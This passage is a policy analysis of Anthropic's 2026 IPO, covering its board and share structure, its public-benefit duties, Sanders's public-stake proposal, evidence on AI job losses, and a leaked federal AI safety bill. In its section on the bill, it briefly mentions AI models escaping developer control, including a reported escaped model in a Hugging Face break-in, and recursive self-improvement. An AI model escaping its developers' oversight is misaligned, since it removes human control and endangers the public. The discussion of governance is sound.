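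Switching to OpenAI or Google wouldn't solve the start-up's problem, because they have the same conflict of interest. The report's evidence of actual mistreatment is a case study of one start-up, which shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how common it is. A neutrality rule wouldn't require the government to own anything. Other work from Vanderbilt University goes further and suggests regulating AI companies somewhat like utilities.

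Kinder writes about people who lose their jobs, and no neutrality rule would help them, because a start-up with fair access to Claude could automate a clerk's work as easily as Anthropic could.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". An ordinary company's directors may also consider the public, but they have less freedom to do so when it costs shareholders money.

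Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. Ortutay (2026) explained in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that doubt against the price.

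Anthropic's directors must consider the interests of workers and customers, but Delaware, where the company is incorporated, lets only shareholders sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In late May 2026, private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Democracy Now!'s *Anthropic Confidentially Files for IPO, as Sen. Sanders Calls for 50% Tax* (2026). At that valuation, 2% of the company was worth about $19 billion. At the offer price in November, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. The listing therefore lowered the threshold so far that a pension fund with a tiny holding could sue.

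Winning would still be very hard. Under Delaware law, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Suppose Anthropic released a product that customers then used to replace 50,000 call-centre workers. The directors could say they had considered the workers and judged that the benefits to everyone else were greater, and a court would almost certainly accept that. The law also requires the company to report on the public benefit only every two years, and only to shareholders.

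Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Profit is much easier to measure than benefit to humanity, and Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure that benefit. If reformers want the public-benefit duty to protect workers, the most direct change would be to let someone other than a shareholder, such as a state attorney general, enforce it. Stricter wording would make little difference while only shareholders can sue.

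### Who controls the board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company, has the largest formal role in filling them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, credits the Trust with the power to appoint and remove four directors, which would be a majority. Ortutay's account of the filing is more detailed and shows that the Trust needs consent for one of the four:

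| Seats | Who chooses the director |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
| 3 | Shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |

Ortutay reported that the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder controls the election of most directors. The Trust's power makes Anthropic such a company, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the other six directors split evenly, the seventh would cast the deciding vote, and neither the Trust nor the founders can fill that seat without the other's agreement.

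Anthropic divides votes from money by issuing five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the three shareholder seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the Trust's directors | No |
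| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' votes far exceed their economic stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. Even then, their single Class F share would carry 50.1% of the vote, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock.

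In a passage Lichtenberg quoted from the filing, Anthropic told investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote or of the election of directors. The company also warned that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

Ordinary shareholders would have more influence in two situations. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share also disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. But the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, KSL reported, so shareholders could replace only some of the directors they elect in any one year.

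This structure is unusual mainly in who holds control. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cited. Founders usually keep control for themselves, but Anthropic's have given a significant part of it to people who don't profit from the company. Anyone worried that investors will press for unsafe releases should prefer this to an ordinary board. But it does little to address the Roosevelt Institute's complaint, because protecting a company from its shareholders doesn't make it accountable to anyone else.

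### How independent the Trust is

Four of the Trust's five seats are filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the Trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise as the expertise it wants from trustees, but not labour or consumer protection.

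Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The founders helped choose the initial trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law programme on AI at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

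The founders can also help abolish the Trust, which requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block abolition, even if outside investors want it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described the danger as founders and employees allying to neutralise the trustees, for example in a dispute over whether to delay a model for two months of extra tests.

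Employees might have reason to join such an alliance. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and employees' equity loses value when the price falls. At the opening bell, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The promise doesn't bind the company, although securities law gives it a reason to be careful with public statements that investors might rely on.

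Earlier experiments of this kind have gone badly. Anthropic, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI are the only companies that have ever given the guardians of a mission the power to override investors inside a for-profit business, according to Fortune's (2026) account of a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but took him back four days later after employees revolted and investors objected.

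OpenAI has since given its overseers a more explicit power over model releases than the Trust has. Stokel-Walker reported that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of OpenAI's controlling foundation can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Frazier found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that gives the board the final decision on releases. To stop a release, the Trust would have to act through the directors it chooses, and replacing them takes time.

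OpenAI's foundation also has a weakness that the Trust avoids. The foundation owns 26% of the business, so it gains when the business does. The attorney general had leverage over OpenAI because its assets had belonged to a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so a state would probably need a new law to get a similar commitment from it.

### Senator Sanders's public stake

Sanders wants the leading AI companies to put 50% of their shares into a new sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, so that the American public receives half of whatever the companies earn for their owners. Half of Anthropic was worth about $875 billion at the first day's closing price, using the larger count of its shares, or about $2,600 for each American. If the fund paid out 3% of its value every year, Anthropic's part would be roughly $77 a person. The other companies would add to that, but the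 payments wouldn't come close to replacing a lost salary.

The Roosevelt Institute values public stakes more for democratic control than for money. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), by the institute's president and a colleague, defends such stakes against critics who overlook what its subtitle calls their "civic dividends". Todd Tucker said on social media that the bigger reason to consider Sanders's plan was "greater democratic control over our era's most disruptive technology" (quoted in *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, 2026).

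Under Anthropic's current share structure, a public fund that acquired half of the Class A shares would have about 25% of the vote. It could vote on only three of the seven board seats, and the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would decide those. The fund might therefore own hundreds of billions of dollars of stock without being able to elect a director. To give the public any control, Congress would have to attach special votes to the fund's shares or override the company's charter.

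If it did, the plan would face the main objection, that it would give the government control of AI. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that both Sanders's and President Trump's plans risk turning AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". The Trump administration has taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum, and it opened talks with OpenAI's chief executive about a possible stake in that company. Trump said of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart", a remark quoted in CEI's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Sacks warned against nationalisation and called Sanders's proposal a "stupidity tax", according to QOSHE's *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

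The objection is strong because the stake would pass from each administration to the next. Supporters who would trust Sanders with half the votes at Anthropic would have to trust his opponents with them too. A government that owned half the company would also have been on both sides of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Public ownership could also weaken regulation by adding to the risk of regulatory capture. If delaying a model for six months reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, a public fund with half the shares would lose almost $90 billion. Officials deciding whether to delay the model would have a financial reason to approve it that they don't have now, and the government's interests would be closer to those of the industry it is supposed to supervise.

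A fund without votes would avoid most of the first problem, because it would share out profits while leaving decisions to the companies. But it would also remove Tucker's bigger reason for the plan. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) separates the two aims by asking which ownership mechanisms redistribute gains and which strengthen oversight. Sanders's plan is much more convincing as a way to redistribute gains than as a way to strengthen oversight.

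The cost of the government taking half of Anthropic depends partly on whether courts would treat it as a tax or as a seizure of property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, including stock. If the government had to pay the market price, taxpayers would spend about $875 billion on shares worth the same amount, and they would gain only if the shares later rose. Porcaro (2026) suggested in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might be able to take control for much less than the company's full value. The votes that matter most are attached to two shares with no claim on profits, so the Nasdaq price is a poor guide to what a court would award for them.

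Anthropic has made a smaller offer of its own, putting 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, which would make this one of the largest charitable commitments ever made. *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the fund might make direct payments to individuals, and The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the labour market could be one of its priorities. But Class N shares have no votes, and Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily, so the fund does not make the company more accountable.

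### Amodei's forecasts and the evidence on jobs

The case for sharing Anthropic's gains is much stronger if its products put large numbers of people out of work. In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, which means between May 2026 and May 2030. He repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, again giving a range of one to five years.

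Five months after the interview, Anthropic sounded less sure than Amodei, writing in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) that both it and outside experts were uncertain how powerful AI would change the economy. It has nevertheless planned for what he described. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes a scenario with 10% unemployment, in which its priority would be more generous unemployment insurance. For unprecedented unemployment, it mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity, so in that extreme case Anthropic is willing to consider a policy of the same general kind as Sanders's plan.

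Unemployment has not risen since Amodei spoke. It was 4.2% in May 2025 and 4.0% in November 2026, when hiring stalled and employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, as HRD America (2026) reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The fall in jobs is too small to mean much, because the survey's margin of error for a monthly change is more than 100,000.

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over 1.5 million people US employers lay off or discharge in a typical month. The bank believes AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

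Amodei's forecast would require a much larger change. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would put roughly 10 million more people out of work. For that to happen by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 250,000 a month, starting now. The early end of his range has already passed without anything like that happening, but the late end is more than three years away and AI models are improving quickly, so the forecast could still come true. Because he said only that this "could" happen, the forecast will be hard to prove wrong even in 2030.

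Goldman's count could be too high or too low. A company that overhired might blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake, while another might replace workers with AI without disclosing it. The count probably misses more people who were never hired than any other group. If ten junior analysts leave a firm over two years and it gives their work to Claude instead of replacing them, nobody is laid off, but ten graduates have to look elsewhere. The unemployment rate can also exclude some of them, since it counts only people who are looking for work.

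Studies of young workers are therefore more informative about entry-level jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, used payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. It did find that young people were entering exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant.

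These results fit the first stage of what Amodei predicted, but they fall far short of a loss of half of all entry-level jobs. They also can't fully separate the effect of AI from other causes. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which would probably have hurt their junior staff even without AI. The Stanford comparison of younger and older workers in the same occupations makes it less likely that these factors explain all of the results, though companies often cut junior hiring first in any downturn.

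AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from that figure would not give the net change in jobs, because the construction figure is for a single point in time, while the layoffs accumulated over three and a half years and many of the people laid off have since found work. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

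*People are not interchangeable units in an AI workforce redesign (Molly Kinder)* (Neely, 2026) summarises Kinder's October essay. Kinder has interviewed dozens of recent graduates and clerical workers about what they might do next, and none wanted to retrain for a data centre job. She criticises leaders who treat workers as if they could easily be moved from one job to another. She cites research by the sociologist Jennie Brand, who found that displaced workers suffer lasting harm to their wellbeing and families even when the new job pays the same. If Kinder is right, AI can seriously harm particular people even while total employment looks healthy.

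### Exaggeration or power

Conservatives who accuse Anthropic of fear-mongering, including Sacks, consider such forecasts exaggerated. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics have long called the company's warnings "doom marketing". The Roosevelt Institute treats the threat to jobs as real. When it introduced its second panel, it listed jobs and savings among the things that concentrated corporate power affects. On current figures, the conservatives have the stronger case about how much AI has affected jobs so far. But the Institute can still ask who would decide how fast AI replaces workers and who would keep the money, even if the forecasts are wrong.

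Anthropic's power over jobs is indirect, because its customers decide whether to dismiss their employees and could use a competitor's model to replace them. Anthropic does control how capable its products are, when it releases them and what they cost compared with a salary.

Anthropic's valuation gives it a reason to want to replace workers on a large scale. To justify the offer price, its annual revenue might eventually have to reach about $200 billion, on fairly generous assumptions about profit. If all of that came from replacing workers who earned $60,000 a year, and employers paid Anthropic a third of the wages they saved, each job would bring in $20,000 a year and the company would need to replace 10 million jobs worldwide. The real number should be much lower, because customers also pay for Claude to help the workers they keep and to do work that nobody did before. But investors who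 expect Anthropic to grow into its price are betting at least partly that employers will use Claude to spend less on labour.

A forecast can also influence employers before the technology is ready. *Out of Office* (Rashkovan, 2026) cites a Harvard Business Review survey in which 90% of executives reported moderate or great value from AI. Yet according to the headline of the article about the survey, companies were laying off workers because of AI's potential, not its performance. If that is right, even an exaggerated forecast can lead to layoffs, which makes the conservatives' complaint about exaggeration part of the Roosevelt Institute's concern about jobs.

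The opposite risk is that governments wait for certainty. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 paper from the progressive Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that doubt about the pace and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This argument is convincing where the help is useful under any forecast. Unemployment insurance is the clearest example, since it costs little extra if the layoffs never come. A 50% public stake is harder to justify this way, because the government would take on the risks of ownership whether or not Amodei turned out to be right.

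## The leaked federal bill and the charge that Anthropic weakens AI law

On 16 October 2026, ten days before Anthropic's prospectus became public, Politico published the confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The leak gave AI safety advocates reason to doubt that Anthropic wants strict rules, which its conservative critics take for granted. A company spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Four days after the leak, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab" as being on the defensive.

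Advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker and might even make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

### What the draft would do

The leaked bill would require AI companies to let independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess their models and practices for catastrophic risk. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

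The government could block a model's release or use only if the danger met all of these conditions:

- The harm is foreseeable and imminent.
- It would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- It would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

To suspend a model, Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. No other agency or official could suspend one.

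An evaluator might find that a model will guide an untrained person through making and spreading a dangerous virus, causing an outbreak that would probably kill 200 people. If the company planned to release the model the next week without fixing it, Commerce could go to court, because the harm involves a biological weapon, the toll is above 50 and the danger is close. If the model would instead help criminals shut down hospital computers, and officials expected 30 deaths and injuries and $400 million in damage, Commerce could not use the bill to stop it. The bill covers cyberattacks, but both figures are below its thresholds. A medical chatbot that recommended fatal doses to 60 patients would pass the casualty threshold but not qualify, because it involves no weapon, cyberattack or escape.

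The Tom's Hardware headline *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* is misleading, because the thresholds limit only the power to block a model. The evaluations would happen whether or not anyone expected a disaster. Commerce wouldn't have to wait for 51 casualties before blocking a model, because the test is whether the harm is likely.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the thresholds came directly from California law. That is true, but in California's SB 53 they help define the catastrophic risks that a company must plan for and write about, so a high threshold mostly means less paperwork. Under the draft, Commerce would have to prove to a judge that a model could do that much harm before anyone could stop it. SB 53 also counts only harm from a single incident. If a federal law did the same, ten attacks that each caused $400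 million in damage would not reach the threshold, even though the total would be $4 billion.

Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the old thresholds were a political compromise that events have made outdated. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved both an escaped model and a cyberattack, as a real case of what advocates could previously only imagine. To block a similar model under the draft, Commerce would probably have had to persuade a judge that the next attack would be far more destructive.

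### Evaluators who compete for customers

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected most to the rules for evaluators. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require outside evaluation, but Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

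The draft's ban on payment by result wouldn't prevent this. One evaluator might spend two months on a model and demand expensive changes, while another approves it in a week. If both charge a flat fee, neither fee depends on the result, but both evaluators know that the company decides whom to hire for its next model.

There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because it is easier to recheck the smoke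 from a chimney than to recheck how dangerous a model is. If anything, that makes it more important who picks the evaluator.

Congress could fix this by letting Commerce assign or license evaluators. Commerce couldn't fix it alone, because the draft would never let it set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim thought this rigidity was indefensible given Anthropic's views on the speed of AI progress. Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, might arrive within a year, which is faster than Congress usually amends a major law.

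### Persuading a judge

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Judges normally give some weight to a regulator's technical findings, but here a judge with no background in AI would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. Mowshowitz pointed out that much of the government's evidence would probably come from an evaluator the company had picked.

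The draft would also tell the judge to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and noted that it doesn't also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He is right that this is lopsided, but it may matter less than he suggests, because a judge who has just heard that a model could imminently kill more than 50 people will have that harm in mind anyway. The wording would matter most in close cases, where the evidence of danger is uncertain and the cost to the company is easy to calculate.

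Cimino said Anthropic wanted a court to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as courts do with dangerous workplaces and chemicals, but also wanted to prevent abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has been notified of the case. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and defend the decision in court soon after.

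The case for his approach is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the government wrongly blocked all of Anthropic's models for three weeks, the company would lose a little under $4 billion in sales at its August pace, which wouldn't ruin it. If a court took three weeks to stop a model that could help someone start an epidemic, nobody could undo the result. But a power to act before a court rules would also be much easier to abuse, and the company has reason to worry about that after its fight with the Pentagon and the restrictions on Fable 5. A temporary order that expired within days unless a judge renewed it would largely address both concerns.

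### What the states would lose

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Other federal laws set a minimum standard and let states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. Anthropic's draft would instead have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting by frontier developers, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It left alone state laws on child safety and civil rights, and Cimino said it also preserved whistleblower laws and the liability rules that state courts apply when someone sues for damages.

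The FRONTIER Act would override the same three state laws, according to Hashim, so preemption itself doesn't explain why advocates preferred it. Bullock had already criticised preemption in its authors' earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have restricted the states for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. He therefore applied the same standard to Anthropic's draft as to this one.

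Anthropic's draft went further in one important way, because it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get than under existing law. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because a state official who sued to stop a model today would rely on general laws written for other purposes. The draft would have replaced these untested powers in 50 states with one explicit federal power that is difficult to use. Whether that would make the public safer depends largely on how willing Commerce would be to use it.

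Cimino also said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. Export controls might count as separate from the ban on other agencies suspending a model, since Commerce administers most of them. If so, Cimino's statement is compatible with the ban, but the draft wouldn't have protected Anthropic from the kind of order it received in June.

The preemption clauses are hard to reconcile with the company's record. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In June 2026 it said state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposal, according to Quartz. Massachusetts is debating a bill that would require outside evaluations every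 four months, and Anthropic has split from OpenAI and Google over it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The leaked draft would have overridden a law like that.

### Whether an AI company should draft the law

Better wording wouldn't satisfy every critic. The technology journalist Brian Merchant titled a piece *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Taken literally, that principle would count against a strict bill from Anthropic as much as a weak one. It has some force, because a company that drafts a law chooses the definitions, the exceptions and what to leave out. But companies and campaign groups of all kinds send draft text to Congress, and proposing a law falls short of governing. The danger is greatest when legislators have nobody else to ask. In this case other people read the text within hours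 and found its weak points, but only because someone had leaked it.

Lansing, who writes for the newsletter Hard Reset, thinks Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation. In her view, endorsing a mild law such as SB 53 is good publicity because it gives a suspicious public something concrete to point to, while the company quietly promotes rules it can live with. She treats the threshold of 50 people as strong evidence and barely argues the point. But the threshold comes from California's law, so it is weaker evidence than she thinks, and the secrecy supports her view better. She also quotes the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". If that is accurate, the company is asking for stricter rules than it finds comfortable, although a risk warning in a prospectus is weak evidence.

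On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, petitioners said that the listing was not worth "risking lives of loved ones", and critics accused the company of retreating on its promises about regulation (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*). Protesters left messages outside its San Francisco headquarters.

Whether Anthropic retreated depends on which of its earlier positions the October draft is compared with. SB 53, which it endorsed in 2025, is mainly about disclosure, so a federal law with compulsory outside evaluation and any power to block a model would go further. But in June 2026 Anthropic had called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and had set a demanding condition for overriding state laws. Compared with that, the October draft was a retreat, and the company made it after the public evidence of danger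 had grown over the summer.

### What Cimino and Amodei admitted

Cimino replied within days of the leak. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see what Anthropic's June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft put those ideas into legal language but did not include everything the company wanted in law. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, in particular so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Those changes would address much of what Bullock and Calvin said about the states. He offered only to continue the discussion about blocking.

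Amodei went further on 7 December, more than two weeks after the shares began trading. He was replying on X to an advocate of AI safeguards who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. He wrote that the company should not have presented the text as though it were a finished bill and that the preemption clauses were too broad, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report that includes a translation of the post. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he also said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task.

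If Amodei didn't read the draft, he probably didn't plan a weak bill while publicly asking for a strong one. But the admission is still embarrassing, because the draft was one of Anthropic's most direct attempts to change federal law, on the subject Amodei says matters most, and his staff gave it to Congress without him reading it. The admission also does little for the company's defence, because legislators who received the text had every reason to treat it as Anthropic's position.

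Amodei rejected the broader accusation that Anthropic has weakened AI law. He said it had been pragmatic, pushing for the strictest rules that could pass at the time, and had drawn criticism from opponents of regulation and from some safety advocates as a result. He then listed what the company would support from now on:

- internal risk assessments
- compulsory testing and audits
- outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's
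- waiting periods to slow recursive self-improvement
- the power to delay or stop a release when safety requires it

He added that federal law should serve mainly as a floor for the states. This reverses the part of the draft he had called too broad, although "mainly" leaves room for exceptions.

These commitments are clearly stronger than the October text, but Anthropic has given up nothing for them so far. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company, and a business can safely support a law that has no chance of passing. Anthropic's support for regulation would be more convincing if it backed amendments that put licensed evaluators and a usable blocking power into a bill that might pass. Amodei told his critic that Anthropic's conduct would soon settle the matter.

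### Capture through weak rules

Anthropic's draft could produce no rules, weak rules and lopsided rules, the three results that most worried the experts in the 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. The states would lose the power to make certain rules, the federal rules replacing them would be weak in the places Bullock and Calvin identified, and the blocking power would cover only three spectacular kinds of disaster.

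A weak law can leave the public worse off than no law if it takes the place of a stronger one. Hashim feared that Anthropic's draft would do this by using up a rare moment when Congress was willing to act. After passing one AI safety law, Congress might consider the subject closed for years, and with state laws overridden, nobody else could tighten the rules.

A proposal can also weaken a law without passing. The interviewed experts mentioned direct advocacy in 13 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel of influence except agenda-setting. Suppose safety groups ask for a blocking threshold of 10 casualties, the rest of the industry asks for 100, and Congress settles halfway, at 55. If Anthropic, the AI company best known for its warnings, then proposes 50, legislators may treat 50 as the strictest reasonable number. Settling halfway between 50 and 100 would put the threshold at 75,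 so the final law would be weaker even though Anthropic asked for something stricter than its competitors did. A similar draft from a company with no reputation for caution would have done less damage.

None of this proves regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss require, among other things, that policy has changed, and Congress hasn't adopted the draft. But the leaked text is better evidence than the conservatives usually have, because it shows what Anthropic asked legislators to do. Anthropic's motive is less clear. Hashim thought that its business interests had won, but he also saw the draft as the work of a firm that wanted protection after a capricious government had targeted it. A company in that position might write the same clauses whether it cared most about profit or feared the White House.

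The safety advocates and the conservatives disagree about what the draft would do. Schachtel's argument depends on audits being expensive enough to crush small competitors, while Bullock predicts cheap, undemanding ones. If Bullock is right, the draft would not have raised rivals' costs by much. It also does not resemble the permission system that Sacks described, since a company could release any model unless Commerce persuaded a judge to intervene.

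Both charges could still be true of Anthropic's wider campaign. The measures Amodei endorsed in December are much more demanding than the draft, and compulsory testing and waiting periods might well hurt a challenger more than they hurt the leading company. Anthropic could therefore be asking for one set of rules that burdens its competitors and another that does too little to restrain Anthropic. A single law could do both if it required costly tests of every large developer but made it nearly impossible for the government to act on the results.

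## Anthropic's defence and whether its warnings are sincere

Anthropic has denied since October 2025 that it wants rules to burden its competitors, mostly by pointing to the companies the rules leave out.

### Amodei's replies to the capture charge

A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, answered "inaccurate claims" about the company without naming Sacks. He said that California's SB 53 exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said he would have preferred a single federal standard, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups use Claude, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

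The exemption answers Sacks's complaint about start-ups well, but the point about customers is weaker. That point holds for start-ups that build products on Claude, but a start-up that helps businesses run open-weight models competes with Anthropic. If a rule drove such a start-up out of the market, some of its customers would probably switch to Claude.

Gavin Baker argued that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies and governments could be more dangerous than spreading it widely, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. In his August 2026 reply, Amodei called this "a false choice". He compared regulation to the courts, which he said can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people".

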